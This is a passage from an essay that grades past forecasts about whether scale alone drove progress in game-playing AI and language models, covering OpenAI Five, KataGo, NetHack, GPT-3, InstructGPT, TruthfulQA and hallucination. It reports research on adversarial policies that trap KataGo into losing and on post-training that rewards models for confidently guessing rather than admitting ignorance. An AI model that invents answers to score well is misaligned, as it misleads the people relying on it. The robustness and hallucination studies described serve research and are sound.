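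Hsu's 2007 claim therefore counts as *arrived by another method*. Most of his critics thought him rash, but his date proved right with a year to spare. The critics were right about the method, however. The champion machine used the Monte Carlo search he had dismissed, and nobody seems to have built the brute-force machine he described. Such a machine might have worked, though programmers' failures with null-move pruning make that doubtful.

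The result Hearn extrapolated also came by another method, about 24 years early. Nobody has run the 2008 version of MoGo on 65,000 times the hardware, but the shrinking gains of 2010 suggest that it would still have been weaker than Kim. Go programs have remained well above the best professionals since AlphaGo, although researchers later found that some have blind spots a prepared human can exploit, much as Kasparov had hoped to do in chess.

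## Did larger training runs alone master video games and make game programs reliable?

Deep Blue and MoGo used extra compute to search further during a game. A reinforcement learning program can also use it to practice beforehand. After each stretch of play, an algorithm adjusts the program's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. To scale this up, engineers run more copies of the game in parallel, average over larger batches of play so that each adjustment depends less on luck, and train for longer. They often enlarge the network as well.

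### Dota 2

The strongest case for scale comes from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, chose about 20,000 actions in a typical 45-minute game, whereas a game of Go takes about 150 moves.

In a long video game, a decision in the fifth minute may matter only in the fortieth, and researchers doubted that existing algorithms could connect the two. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) acknowledged that researchers, including its own staff, had generally expected long games to require fundamental advances. The advance they usually suggested was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one level of a system sets goals and another chooses the steps to reach them. Irpan (2018), a reinforcement-learning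 researcher, had also expected long games to require more than the standard algorithm.

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. It discounts later rewards: a reward *k* steps away counts γ^*k* times as much as an immediate one. OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997, which gave rewards a half-life of about 2,300 steps, or five minutes at 7.5 actions a second. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced the algorithm was half a second.

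By June 2018 OpenAI Five was practising the equivalent of 180 years of Dota a day and beating amateur teams. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Quartz that "as long as the AI can explore, it will learn, given enough time". The team hoped the program would beat top professionals that August, but it lost both games. OpenAI concluded in *The International 2018* (2018) that it needed more training, bug fixes and fewer hand-written rules. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI put the difference down to eight times more training compute and wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

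*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports total training compute of about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP (770 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400). DeepMind later used about nine times as much to train Chinchilla. The Dota 2 network had 159 million parameters, and each batch held up to three million time steps.

But people had designed much of the system by hand. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let one player control several units. Scripts controlled the order in which heroes bought items and the courier that delivered them. The program received the state of the game as a list of numbers instead of screen images. It received rewards for gold, kills and other signs of progress as well as for winning. A bot trained on wins and losses alone for the simpler one-against-one game learned about ten times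 more slowly and reached only semi-professional level.

The eightfold increase in compute also explains less than it appears to. During the ten months of training, the team changed the network, the code and the supported rules more than twenty times, carrying the old parameters over each time. Afterwards they trained a fresh network, Rerun, with the final settings from the start. It used 150 petaflop/s-days and beat the champion version in over 98 percent of games. By OpenAI's figures, the version that lost in August 2018 had used about 100, so with the final settings, about 50 percent more compute was enough to surpass the champion. Much of the rest of the increase went to training while the network, code and rules were still changing.

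Smaller experiments showed that the gains from compute depended on how it was used. Early in training, the program reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast with a batch eight times larger. Learning slowed markedly when the experience in a batch was a few minutes out of date, and using each piece of experience two or three times halved the speed of learning. Berner and colleagues concluded that the quality of the data mattered even more than the amount of compute.

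In June 2018, OpenAI claimed that a known algorithm could learn long-term planning at a large but achievable scale. For the restricted game, that claim *held*. OpenAI already had the shaped rewards and most of the scripts in place when it made the claim, and it added no new learning algorithm afterwards. The team's narrower expectation, that adding more heroes would stay easy, failed. They had guessed this because training slowed very little when they went from 5 heroes to 18. With 25, the program's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players but not professional level in time for the final. The result they expected had *not arrived* when OpenAI retired the program, and no later system seems to have beaten professionals at the unrestricted game.

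### Games that needed something else

Berner and colleagues also hypothesised that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two sides that can be simulated in parallel on a large enough scale. StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and hundreds of units, would have been a natural test. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at the game in 2019 with training on a similar scale, but it also used other methods. It began by imitating human games, and statistics from human replays continued to guide its choices during training. It practised in a league of programs, some of which trained specifically to beat certain others, rather than only against itself. Nobody seems to have published a plain self-play run of that size for StarCraft, so the general hypothesis *cannot be graded*.

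Brockman's condition, "as long as the AI can explore", matters most in games with few rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring a single point. A program that starts with random actions almost never gets the key, so it has nothing to learn from. Running more games in parallel hardly helps. If reaching the key took 20 correct choices in a row among four options, a random player would need about a trillion attempts, and one more choice would require four times as many.

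Researchers achieved high scores in Montezuma's Revenge through new ways of exploring rather than larger training runs alone. Some added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Another method, Go-Explore, stored the places it had reached, returned to a promising one and explored from there, then trained a network to imitate the best routes. Brockman's general statement cannot be graded, because one can blame any failure on a lack of exploration.

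Go-Explore's original approach relied on returning to the same place, which is difficult in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that generates new levels for every game. In 2022 the best neural networks scored less than a tenth as much as AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules, and the researchers who measured this called for significant research advances. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues asked whether scale could close the gap instead. They trained networks to predict AutoAscend's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. As compute increased, the loss fell and the game score rose, with power laws relating compute to loss and loss to score.

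They then used these fits to calculate the loss a network would need to match AutoAscend's score of about 10,000, the compute needed to reach that loss, and the best division of that compute between network size and data. They arrived at 43 million parameters and 144 billion samples. A different way of fitting the same runs gave 17 million and 362 billion, so the forecast was imprecise. Guided by an earlier version of the fit, they trained a network with 30 million parameters on 115 billion samples. It scored about 50% higher than earlier networks but fell short of 10,000.

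In a later version of the paper, Tuyls and colleagues forecast the loss of a new network almost perfectly, but the score levelled off. With one type of character, their best network averaged 7,784 points, compared with 17,274 in the games it had learned from. In most of the Atari games they tried, the score had kept rising to the expert's level. One likely reason is that AutoAscend keeps track of the distant past and of details that the network never received. Making the network larger can't supply that missing information. The forecast of expert play gets the grade *not arrived*.

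Language models have since overtaken this work. In November 2024, The Decoder reported that none got beyond 1.5 percent progress in NetHack on BALROG, a benchmark of games. That measure, which *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) also uses, is a human player's chance of going on to win from the dungeon and experience levels reached. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt. Kenny, who ran it and describes the win in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), had believed in January that winning would take a meticulously handmade interface. Instead, the model wrote its own interface, kept notes in files and could consult NetHack's source code. The win therefore came from a different method than training a larger imitator of AutoAscend.

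Results on other games are similar but uneven. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, found that the best models win this card game more than 90 percent of the time at the easiest setting and at most 20 percent of the time at the hardest. *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 finished the game in that time by writing 2,783 small programs, though they died 605 times on the Easy setting.

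Part of this progress comes from how people set up the models. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), giving a model a searchable log of its own play raised its score on unfamiliar puzzle games by 16 to 21 percentage points, with no change to the model. Written advice can help much less. When the research group Epoch AI gave agents an experienced player's strategy guide to the card game Earthborne Rangers, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives.

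### A scaling law for a board game

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found a case where extrapolation worked well. The algorithm was AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that uses no human games. Its network proposes moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network learns to imitate the improved choices. The game was Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board that can have any size. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played saved versions of them against each other. Between random and perfect play, the best rating that a given amount of training compute could buy was about

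rating ≈ 510 · log₁₀(FLOP) − 430 · (board width) − 4,400

where zero is perfect play. Doubling the compute adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three against the previous version. A board one row wider costs 430 points, and winning them back takes 10^(430/510), or about seven times, as much compute.

Curves fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly as Jones included more board sizes. The claim that the same method would reach near-perfect play on 9×9 boards with a predictable amount of compute *held*, although Jones tested it on runs that were already complete. Training could also replace search, with ten times more training reducing the search needed during play by a factor of about fifteen.

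The fit excludes boards larger than 9×9 because Jones had no perfect player to compare with at those sizes. It also doesn't show that other games behave the same way, though *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago. The fit describes only one training method. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) changed several details of AlphaZero's method, for instance by having the network also predict who would own each point of the board. The resulting program, KataGo, reached roughly professional strength with about a fifth of the self-play compute of Leela Zero, a close copy of AlphaZero.

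More importantly, a rating measures results only against a particular group of opponents. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Jones's networks all came from the same kind of training, so the fit could not predict how they would do against an opponent that played to exploit their mistakes.

### Strong programs with cheap weaknesses

OpenAI looked for such mistakes by opening OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019. The program won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 percent without the 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams still beat it. It had shown signs of brittleness the year before, when it lost a game after the audience deliberately gave it bad heroes (OpenAI, 2018). PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) describes how professionals trapped it in situations it couldn't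 escape. But four days of human play is a mild test, and nobody seems to have trained a program specifically to beat OpenAI Five.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query but whose parameters it couldn't read. Its training took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99 percent until just before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 percent of games. He even won after giving it nine free stones.

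KataGo's developer then started 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine of training the defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer. The table gives results for attackers trained against each program. "Positions" means positions examined per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at about 64.

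| Program under attack | Positions | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, over twice as much such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
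| The same, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

About 2,400 times as much search raised the undefended KataGo's win rate only from 3 to 28 percent, and at that setting a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The transformer's losses suggest that the type of network is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that trains only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly.

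The results don't settle whether much more training of this kind would work. Defending against a known attack takes little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a faster way of finding attacks might change the outcome. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that far more adversarial training would make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical, and the 4 percent in the table gives that some support. But the last attacker in the same experiment used only 26 percent of the defender's training compute and still won 42 percent of games against a much deeper search. Its rings differed from earlier ones in ways that people find trivial.

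Wang and colleagues tested the hope that scaling would make systems robust without special effort, because better average play would also bring reliability in the worst case. For Go, the grade is *not arrived*. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single data-centre chip and was far stronger than any human, and no Go program since seems to have withstood a newly trained attacker.

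## Which language abilities came from larger models, and which needed other training?

KataGo had to generate its own practice games, but a program that learns language can use text people have already written. Long before large neural networks, some researchers argued that collecting more text would help a program more than improving its design. In 2001 Banko and Brill, at Microsoft, trained four simple programs to choose between easily confused words such as "principal" and "principle". All four were still improving at a billion words of training text, about a thousand times the usual amount.

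In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), all at Google, argued from such results that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, and that for many tasks a program could represent language well enough with words and combinations of words. Translation was one of their main examples. The systems of the time took millions of matching phrases from documents in two languages, counted how often each pair occurred, and used a second set of counts to pick the combination that read most naturally.

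In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared a phrase-based system with a neural network as both were trained on increasing amounts of English and Spanish text. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output overlaps with a human translation. With 0.4 million words, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 and the network 1.6. The network overtook it at about 15 million words, and at 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. Training the phrase-based system's language model on another two billion words raised the system's score to 30.4, still below the network's.

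*The Scaling Hypothesis* places GPT-3 in a tradition of neural methods that overtake older ones once there is enough data. That is a fair reading, but it also means that more data helped neural methods more than the older ones. Google began replacing its phrase-based translation system with a neural one in 2016, and by 2024 general-purpose language models were winning most language pairs at the main annual translation contest. The claim that counting words and phrases would be enough, given more text, gets the grade *arrived by another method*.

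### What grew between GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an unusually clean test of how model size affects ability. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The 1.3-billion-parameter model is close in size to GPT-2. The team then tested every model on dozens of tasks without further training. In the "few-shot" setting, the input contained some solved examples, usually between 10 and 100, before a new problem. The table shows some of the few-shot results.

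| Task (percent correct unless stated) | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
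| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.1 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| School reading tests (RACE-h; chance is 25) | 41.4 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 46.8 |
| Same word, same sense? (WiC; chance is 50) | 53.0 | 53.1 | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Does one text follow from another? (ANLI, round 2; chance is 33) | 31.4 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 34.0 |
| Spelling a reversed word forwards | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

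Larger models also learned more from the examples, though the training method was the same at every size. One task was to recover words such as "reciprocal" from versions with spaces and punctuation marks between the letters. The 1.3-billion-parameter model got none right without an example and only 4 percent with 100 examples. The 175-billion-parameter model got 8 percent right without an example, 45 percent with one and 67 percent with 100.

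Addition improved most sharply. Gwern's explanation is that a network can store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space needed for a general addition procedure. Memorising therefore takes less space in a small model, until the training text contains too many different sums. OpenAI's team searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 was not simply recalling those answers.

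GPT-3 had not learned addition in general either. It got 80.4 percent of three-digit sums right. Those answers have three or four digits, so if its errors were independent, it got about 94 percent of individual digits right. At that rate it would have solved about 71 percent of five-digit sums, but it solved 9.3 percent, so it made far more mistakes per digit on longer numbers. This is partly because language models process numbers in irregular chunks rather than digit by digit, which, as Gwern points out, hurt GPT-3's arithmetic in particular.

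Some of the jumps look less sudden on closer inspection. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that as models grew, the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly, both for sums and for a simple question of fact. The researchers asked models of different sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave almost no probability to either correct answer. Larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions. They had apparently learned that the answer was a president, but not which one. Only even larger models got both right. So the probability of a right answer can rise steadily while behaviour passes through distinct stages.

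Translation improved more gradually, and scores depended on the direction. GPT-3's few-shot score from Romanian into English was 39.5, close to the 39.9 of the best system trained for the task. Its score from English into Romanian was 21.0, compared with 38.5 for the best trained system. About 93 percent of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, so the text contained far more good English than good Romanian.

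Scores in the last four rows of the table barely changed. For reversed words, the chunks are again a likely cause, since a model that receives "defeat" as one or two units has little direct information about its letters. For WiC and ANLI, which require comparing two passages, OpenAI's team suspected the design, because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right. But Google's PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, scored above chance on WiC. A larger model of this kind could therefore learn to compare word senses, at least well enough to beat chance. Someone judging only from the earlier failures of GPT-3 and Chinchilla would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't.

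### What people forecast from these scores

In the summer of 2020, *Predictions for GPT-N* fitted trends by eye to OpenAI's results and concluded that about half of the tested skills would probably not improve much in larger models. These included RACE, WiC, translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text. It expected trivia, arithmetic and anagrams, among other skills, to keep improving. It also warned that trends based on eight data points were very uncertain. For example, the "near exponential" trend for reversed words was based on scores below half a percent.

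Readers raised two good objections. One reader pointed out that accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so a curve that starts high has to flatten even if the model keeps improving. Another, a translator, thought BLEU scores greatly understated GPT-3's ability. The model could switch between registers of Indonesian and explain cultural references, although only 0.06 percent of its training text was in Indonesian.

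The abilities that the post expected to level off improved more than it predicted. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 79.3 percent, PaLM scored 83.8, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3 in 2023. On RACE-h, Chinchilla scored 82.3 percent, up from GPT-3's 46.8, with less than half the parameters but nearly five times the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the two RACE-h results are not directly comparable because they phrased the questions differently, so some of the gain may come from the phrasing. The forecast for these tasks *cannot be graded*, because the post said only that scaling would not yield "fantastic results" on them. The forecast that translation would level off is graded *held with added methods*, because the language models that now win translation contests are bigger but have also had a good deal of post-training. Arithmetic gets the same grade, because today's models add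 long numbers reliably by writing out the steps or running a program.

Gwern made a bolder forecast in 2020, that tests like WinoGrande "would fall by 10t parameters", meaning 10 trillion. In WinoGrande, a model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to, and guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-3's score rose from 70.0 to 77.7 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, or 6.8 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a model with 10 trillion parameters would score about 90, compared with 94 for humans. PaLM scored 85.1, above the 81 expected from the same trend, though it also had 2.6 times as much training text as GPT-3. The forecast held if "fall" means beating 84.6, which OpenAI listed as the record for specially trained systems, since PaLM did so with far fewer than 10 trillion parameters. It cannot be graded if "fall" means reaching human level at 10 trillion parameters, because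 no developer has published a WinoGrande score for a model that size.

The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* replied to the enthusiasts' argument from falling loss by forecasting that larger language models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. This forecast *cannot be graded* as it stands, because people can disagree indefinitely about what counts as a new way of being smart.

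In May 2022 Gwern published *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a longer list of forecasts for the following two years, and later added his own verdicts in brackets. The table gives the entries about the abilities or design of language models.

| Forecast, May 2022 | Gwern's later note | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained and code-writing models will keep getting better | None | *Held with added methods* |
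| Training models on their own best answers, and letting them reason in writing, will bring further striking gains | In 2025, still no end to the gains | *Held with added methods* |
| Models of PaLM's size, trained on enough data, will show new abilities | None | *Cannot be graded*: he named no ability |
| Models will learn continually, without forgetting, if developers simply keep training them | Research supports it, but nobody uses it in practice yet | *Cannot be graded*: nobody has tried it at the scale meant |
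| Simple networks without attention, the transformer's way of relating words to each other, may do as well at scale | Still plausible, but "distinctly inferior" so far | *Not arrived* |

Few claims on the list are about scale alone. The two forecasts that did best relied on new training or new ways of using a model. Gwern also predicted that PaLM would remain the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). Going by published figures, he was right for the two years he had in mind. His prediction followed from the Chinchilla result.

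Gwern says his most important wrong prediction was that the largest companies would keep their models out of public view for fear of bad publicity. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its rivals rushed to follow. Gwern describes ChatGPT as "a somewhat improved InstructGPT" with a more convenient interface, and InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 in its training rather than its size.

### Following instructions

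In 2020, Gwern credited GPT-3 with learning to follow directions, but it did so unreliably. A model trained only to predict text treats an instruction as the start of a document, so when asked to explain the moon landing to a child, it may produce a list of similar requests. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern reasons that instruction following would improve slowly with size because it helps to predict the next token only "once in a great while". Learning facts lowers the loss much more, so a model memorises an enormous number of them first.

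In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that about 40 contractors had written to some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network learned to predict these rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. The team trained the resulting model, InstructGPT, in three sizes.

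Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took about 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

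The test favoured InstructGPT in some ways. Most prompts came from customers already using earlier instruction-trained models, and the raters came from the same group of contractors who had produced the training data, though newly hired raters had similar preferences. The result also doesn't mean that the small model knew as much as the larger one. InstructGPT's larger versions still did better than its smaller ones. The feedback training also made the models worse at some standard tests, including French translation, until the team mixed ordinary text prediction back in.

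Still, a small amount of different training improved instruction-following more than a hundredfold increase in parameters did. The claim that models would follow instructions reliably once they were large enough therefore gets the grade *arrived by another method*. All the leading chatbots since then have used some form of post-training for this purpose.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

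Larger models got better at following instructions, but they appeared to get less truthful on *TruthfulQA*, a test built by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, invite answers based on popular misconceptions. A model that imitates web text well will also imitate people's common mistakes. People answered 94 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 58 percent for the best model, a version of GPT-3. In most of the model families, the largest models were the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17 percentage points less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

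There are two reasons to be careful with this trend. TruthfulQA left out many questions that the largest GPT-3 had answered correctly, which lowered that model's score in particular, although other model families showed the same pattern. Small models also scored as truthful partly because they gave vague or irrelevant answers, which are rarely false. On matched trivia questions that didn't involve a misconception, larger models did better, as usual.

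Lin and her co-authors concluded that scaling alone was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than training models to do something other than imitate web text. Chinchilla provided the first serious evidence against this conclusion. It scored 43.6 percent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without examples in the prompt, compared with 29.5 percent for Gopher, a larger model trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that this suggested better modelling of ordinary training data could bring large gains by itself.

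GPT-4's results, however, supported Lin and her co-authors. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the model was only slightly better than its predecessor on *TruthfulQA* before post-training, and much better afterwards. More text and feedback training both helped, so the ability *held with added methods*. The benchmark is a poor measure of current models because their training text probably includes its questions and answers.

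In 2022 researchers offered $250,000 in prizes for other tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning entries, none of which earned more than a third prize. One told the model to treat π as 462 and then asked for its first digit, and larger models were more likely to answer 3. Another described a person who turned down a bad bet that would have won by luck, and asked whether the decision was right. The researchers found that larger models sometimes repeated memorised text instead of following the prompt, and that many of the tasks contained an easier task that distracted from the real one.

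Wei, Kim and colleagues then ran the same 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to five times the training compute of any in the contest (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks, and on six it fell and then rose again. They suggest that a small model can do neither the real task nor the distracting one and so guesses, a medium-sized model does the distracting one, and a large model can distinguish the two. Showing the models a solved example, or having them reason in writing, removed much of the remaining decline.

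The view that a bad trend would reverse with enough scale was correct for those six tasks. The trend on the other four had not yet reversed at PaLM's size. GPT-4 later answered every question of the betting task correctly, though post-training may have helped. Either way, medium-sized models would have been a poor basis for a forecast, since performance on the U-shaped tasks was still falling at the largest size most researchers could test.

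### Invented facts

Language models also produce made-up facts, such as a false date of birth or a court case that never took place. Users noticed this early. The translator who praised GPT-3's Indonesian in 2020 advised others to include in the prompt a meaningless question with the answer "I don't know", because otherwise the model would make up answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly.

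After ChatGPT's release, several industry leaders expected the problem of invented facts to be solved quickly. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, wrote that it would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would take a year and a half to two years to get to a "much, much better place", after which people would no longer talk about the problem. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, predicted that there would be no robust solution in 2024.

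Size helped with factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to be hard for its models, GPT-4o answered 62 percent wrong, while the much larger GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered 37 percent wrong. Newer reasoning models didn't always make fewer factual errors. On questions about public figures, OpenAI's o3 invented answers 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, both correct and false.

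In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, explained why these errors persist. Their first argument concerns pre-training. A model can infer facts that follow a pattern, but a stranger's birthday follows none. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has learned to match the text's statistics will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong when it answers. More text would repeat some of these birthdays, but it would also add people whose birthdays appear only once. Scale alone therefore shifts the errors towards more obscure facts.

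The second argument is that post-training rewards guessing when it aims for high benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10 percent sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent sure, because at 90 percent the expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

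OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, the older o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly but gave about a third as many wrong answers, a reduction that need not come from a larger model.

SimpleQA is harder than everyday use. In August 2025, OpenAI reported error rates on real ChatGPT prompts with web search available. GPT-5's answers contained a major factual error 4.8 percent of the time when the model reasoned first and 11.6 percent when it didn't, compared with 22 percent for o3 and 20.6 percent for GPT-4o. One major error in every 20 answers is a great improvement, but it doesn't meet Suleyman's forecast that the problem would be "largely eliminated". Marcus was right about 2024, and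 chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence at the end of 2026. Suleyman's forecast is therefore rated *not arrived*, as is the part of Altman's about people no longer discussing the problem. Altman's "much, much better place" *held with added methods*, including web search, reasoning before answering and rewards for admitting ignorance.

### Did post-training add these abilities or bring them out?

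Supporters of scaling respond to InstructGPT and similar results by saying that pre-training had already created the ability, and that the later training only taught the model to show it. This is what Pachocki means by "harnessing" the intelligence of a text predictor.

The best evidence for the reply may be in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, where the model averaged 73.7 percent on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before feedback training and 74.0 percent after it. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also supports the reply. It describes a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. That many examples can teach a format and a tone but not much about the world, yet raters found the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases.

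The reply also partly fits the problem of invented facts. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well. About 70 percent of the exam answers to which it gave a 70 percent probability were right. After post-training, the match was noticeably worse. The pre-trained model had the information needed to say "I don't know", and post-training partly degraded it.

But an ability is of limited use if users can't access it, and the early claims were about what machines would do. Nobody has shown that a much larger GPT-3 without feedback training would have followed instructions reliably or admitted ignorance, and the theory of Kalai and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it would have admitted ignorance. The exam comparison is also narrow, because multiple-choice questions measure stored knowledge and short inferences, where pre-training should matter most. For long chains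 of reasoning, which a model can practise on problems with checkable answers, it is much less clear that later training only brings out abilities the model already has.

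## Did mathematics and reasoning follow from larger models?

Mathematics is a good test of whether model size alone produces long chains of reasoning, because a program can check the final answer. In 2021, two research groups measured how language models' scores on mathematics problems rose with the number of parameters. Both calculated that doing well would require a model larger than anyone could build.

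### Two extrapolations from 2021

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, such as finding how many cookies each of 16 people gets from four batches of two dozen. The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on 7,500 of the problems with written solutions. The 6-billion-parameter model then solved 20.6 percent of the test problems. Assuming that every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points, the team estimated that reaching 80 percent would take 10¹⁶ parameters.

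Going from 6 billion to 10¹⁶ parameters takes 6.2 tenfold increases, so the estimate implies a gain of 59.4 / 6.2, or about 9.5 points, for each. At that rate, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 should score about 35 percent, and a model would need to be 57,000 times larger to reach 80 percent. Cobbe and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and used it to argue for a different method. They had the fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate how likely each was to be correct. Submitting the highest-rated solution helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, and brought the best score to 55 percent. The score rose with up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because more wrong solutions make it more likely that the verifier will rate one of them highest.

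The other extrapolation concerned much harder problems. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. One of the easier ones asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose if he has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (seven). On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The best model was a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 6.9 percent. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion scored 5.4. On the same assumption as before, the team estimated that 40 percent would take about 10³⁵ parameters:

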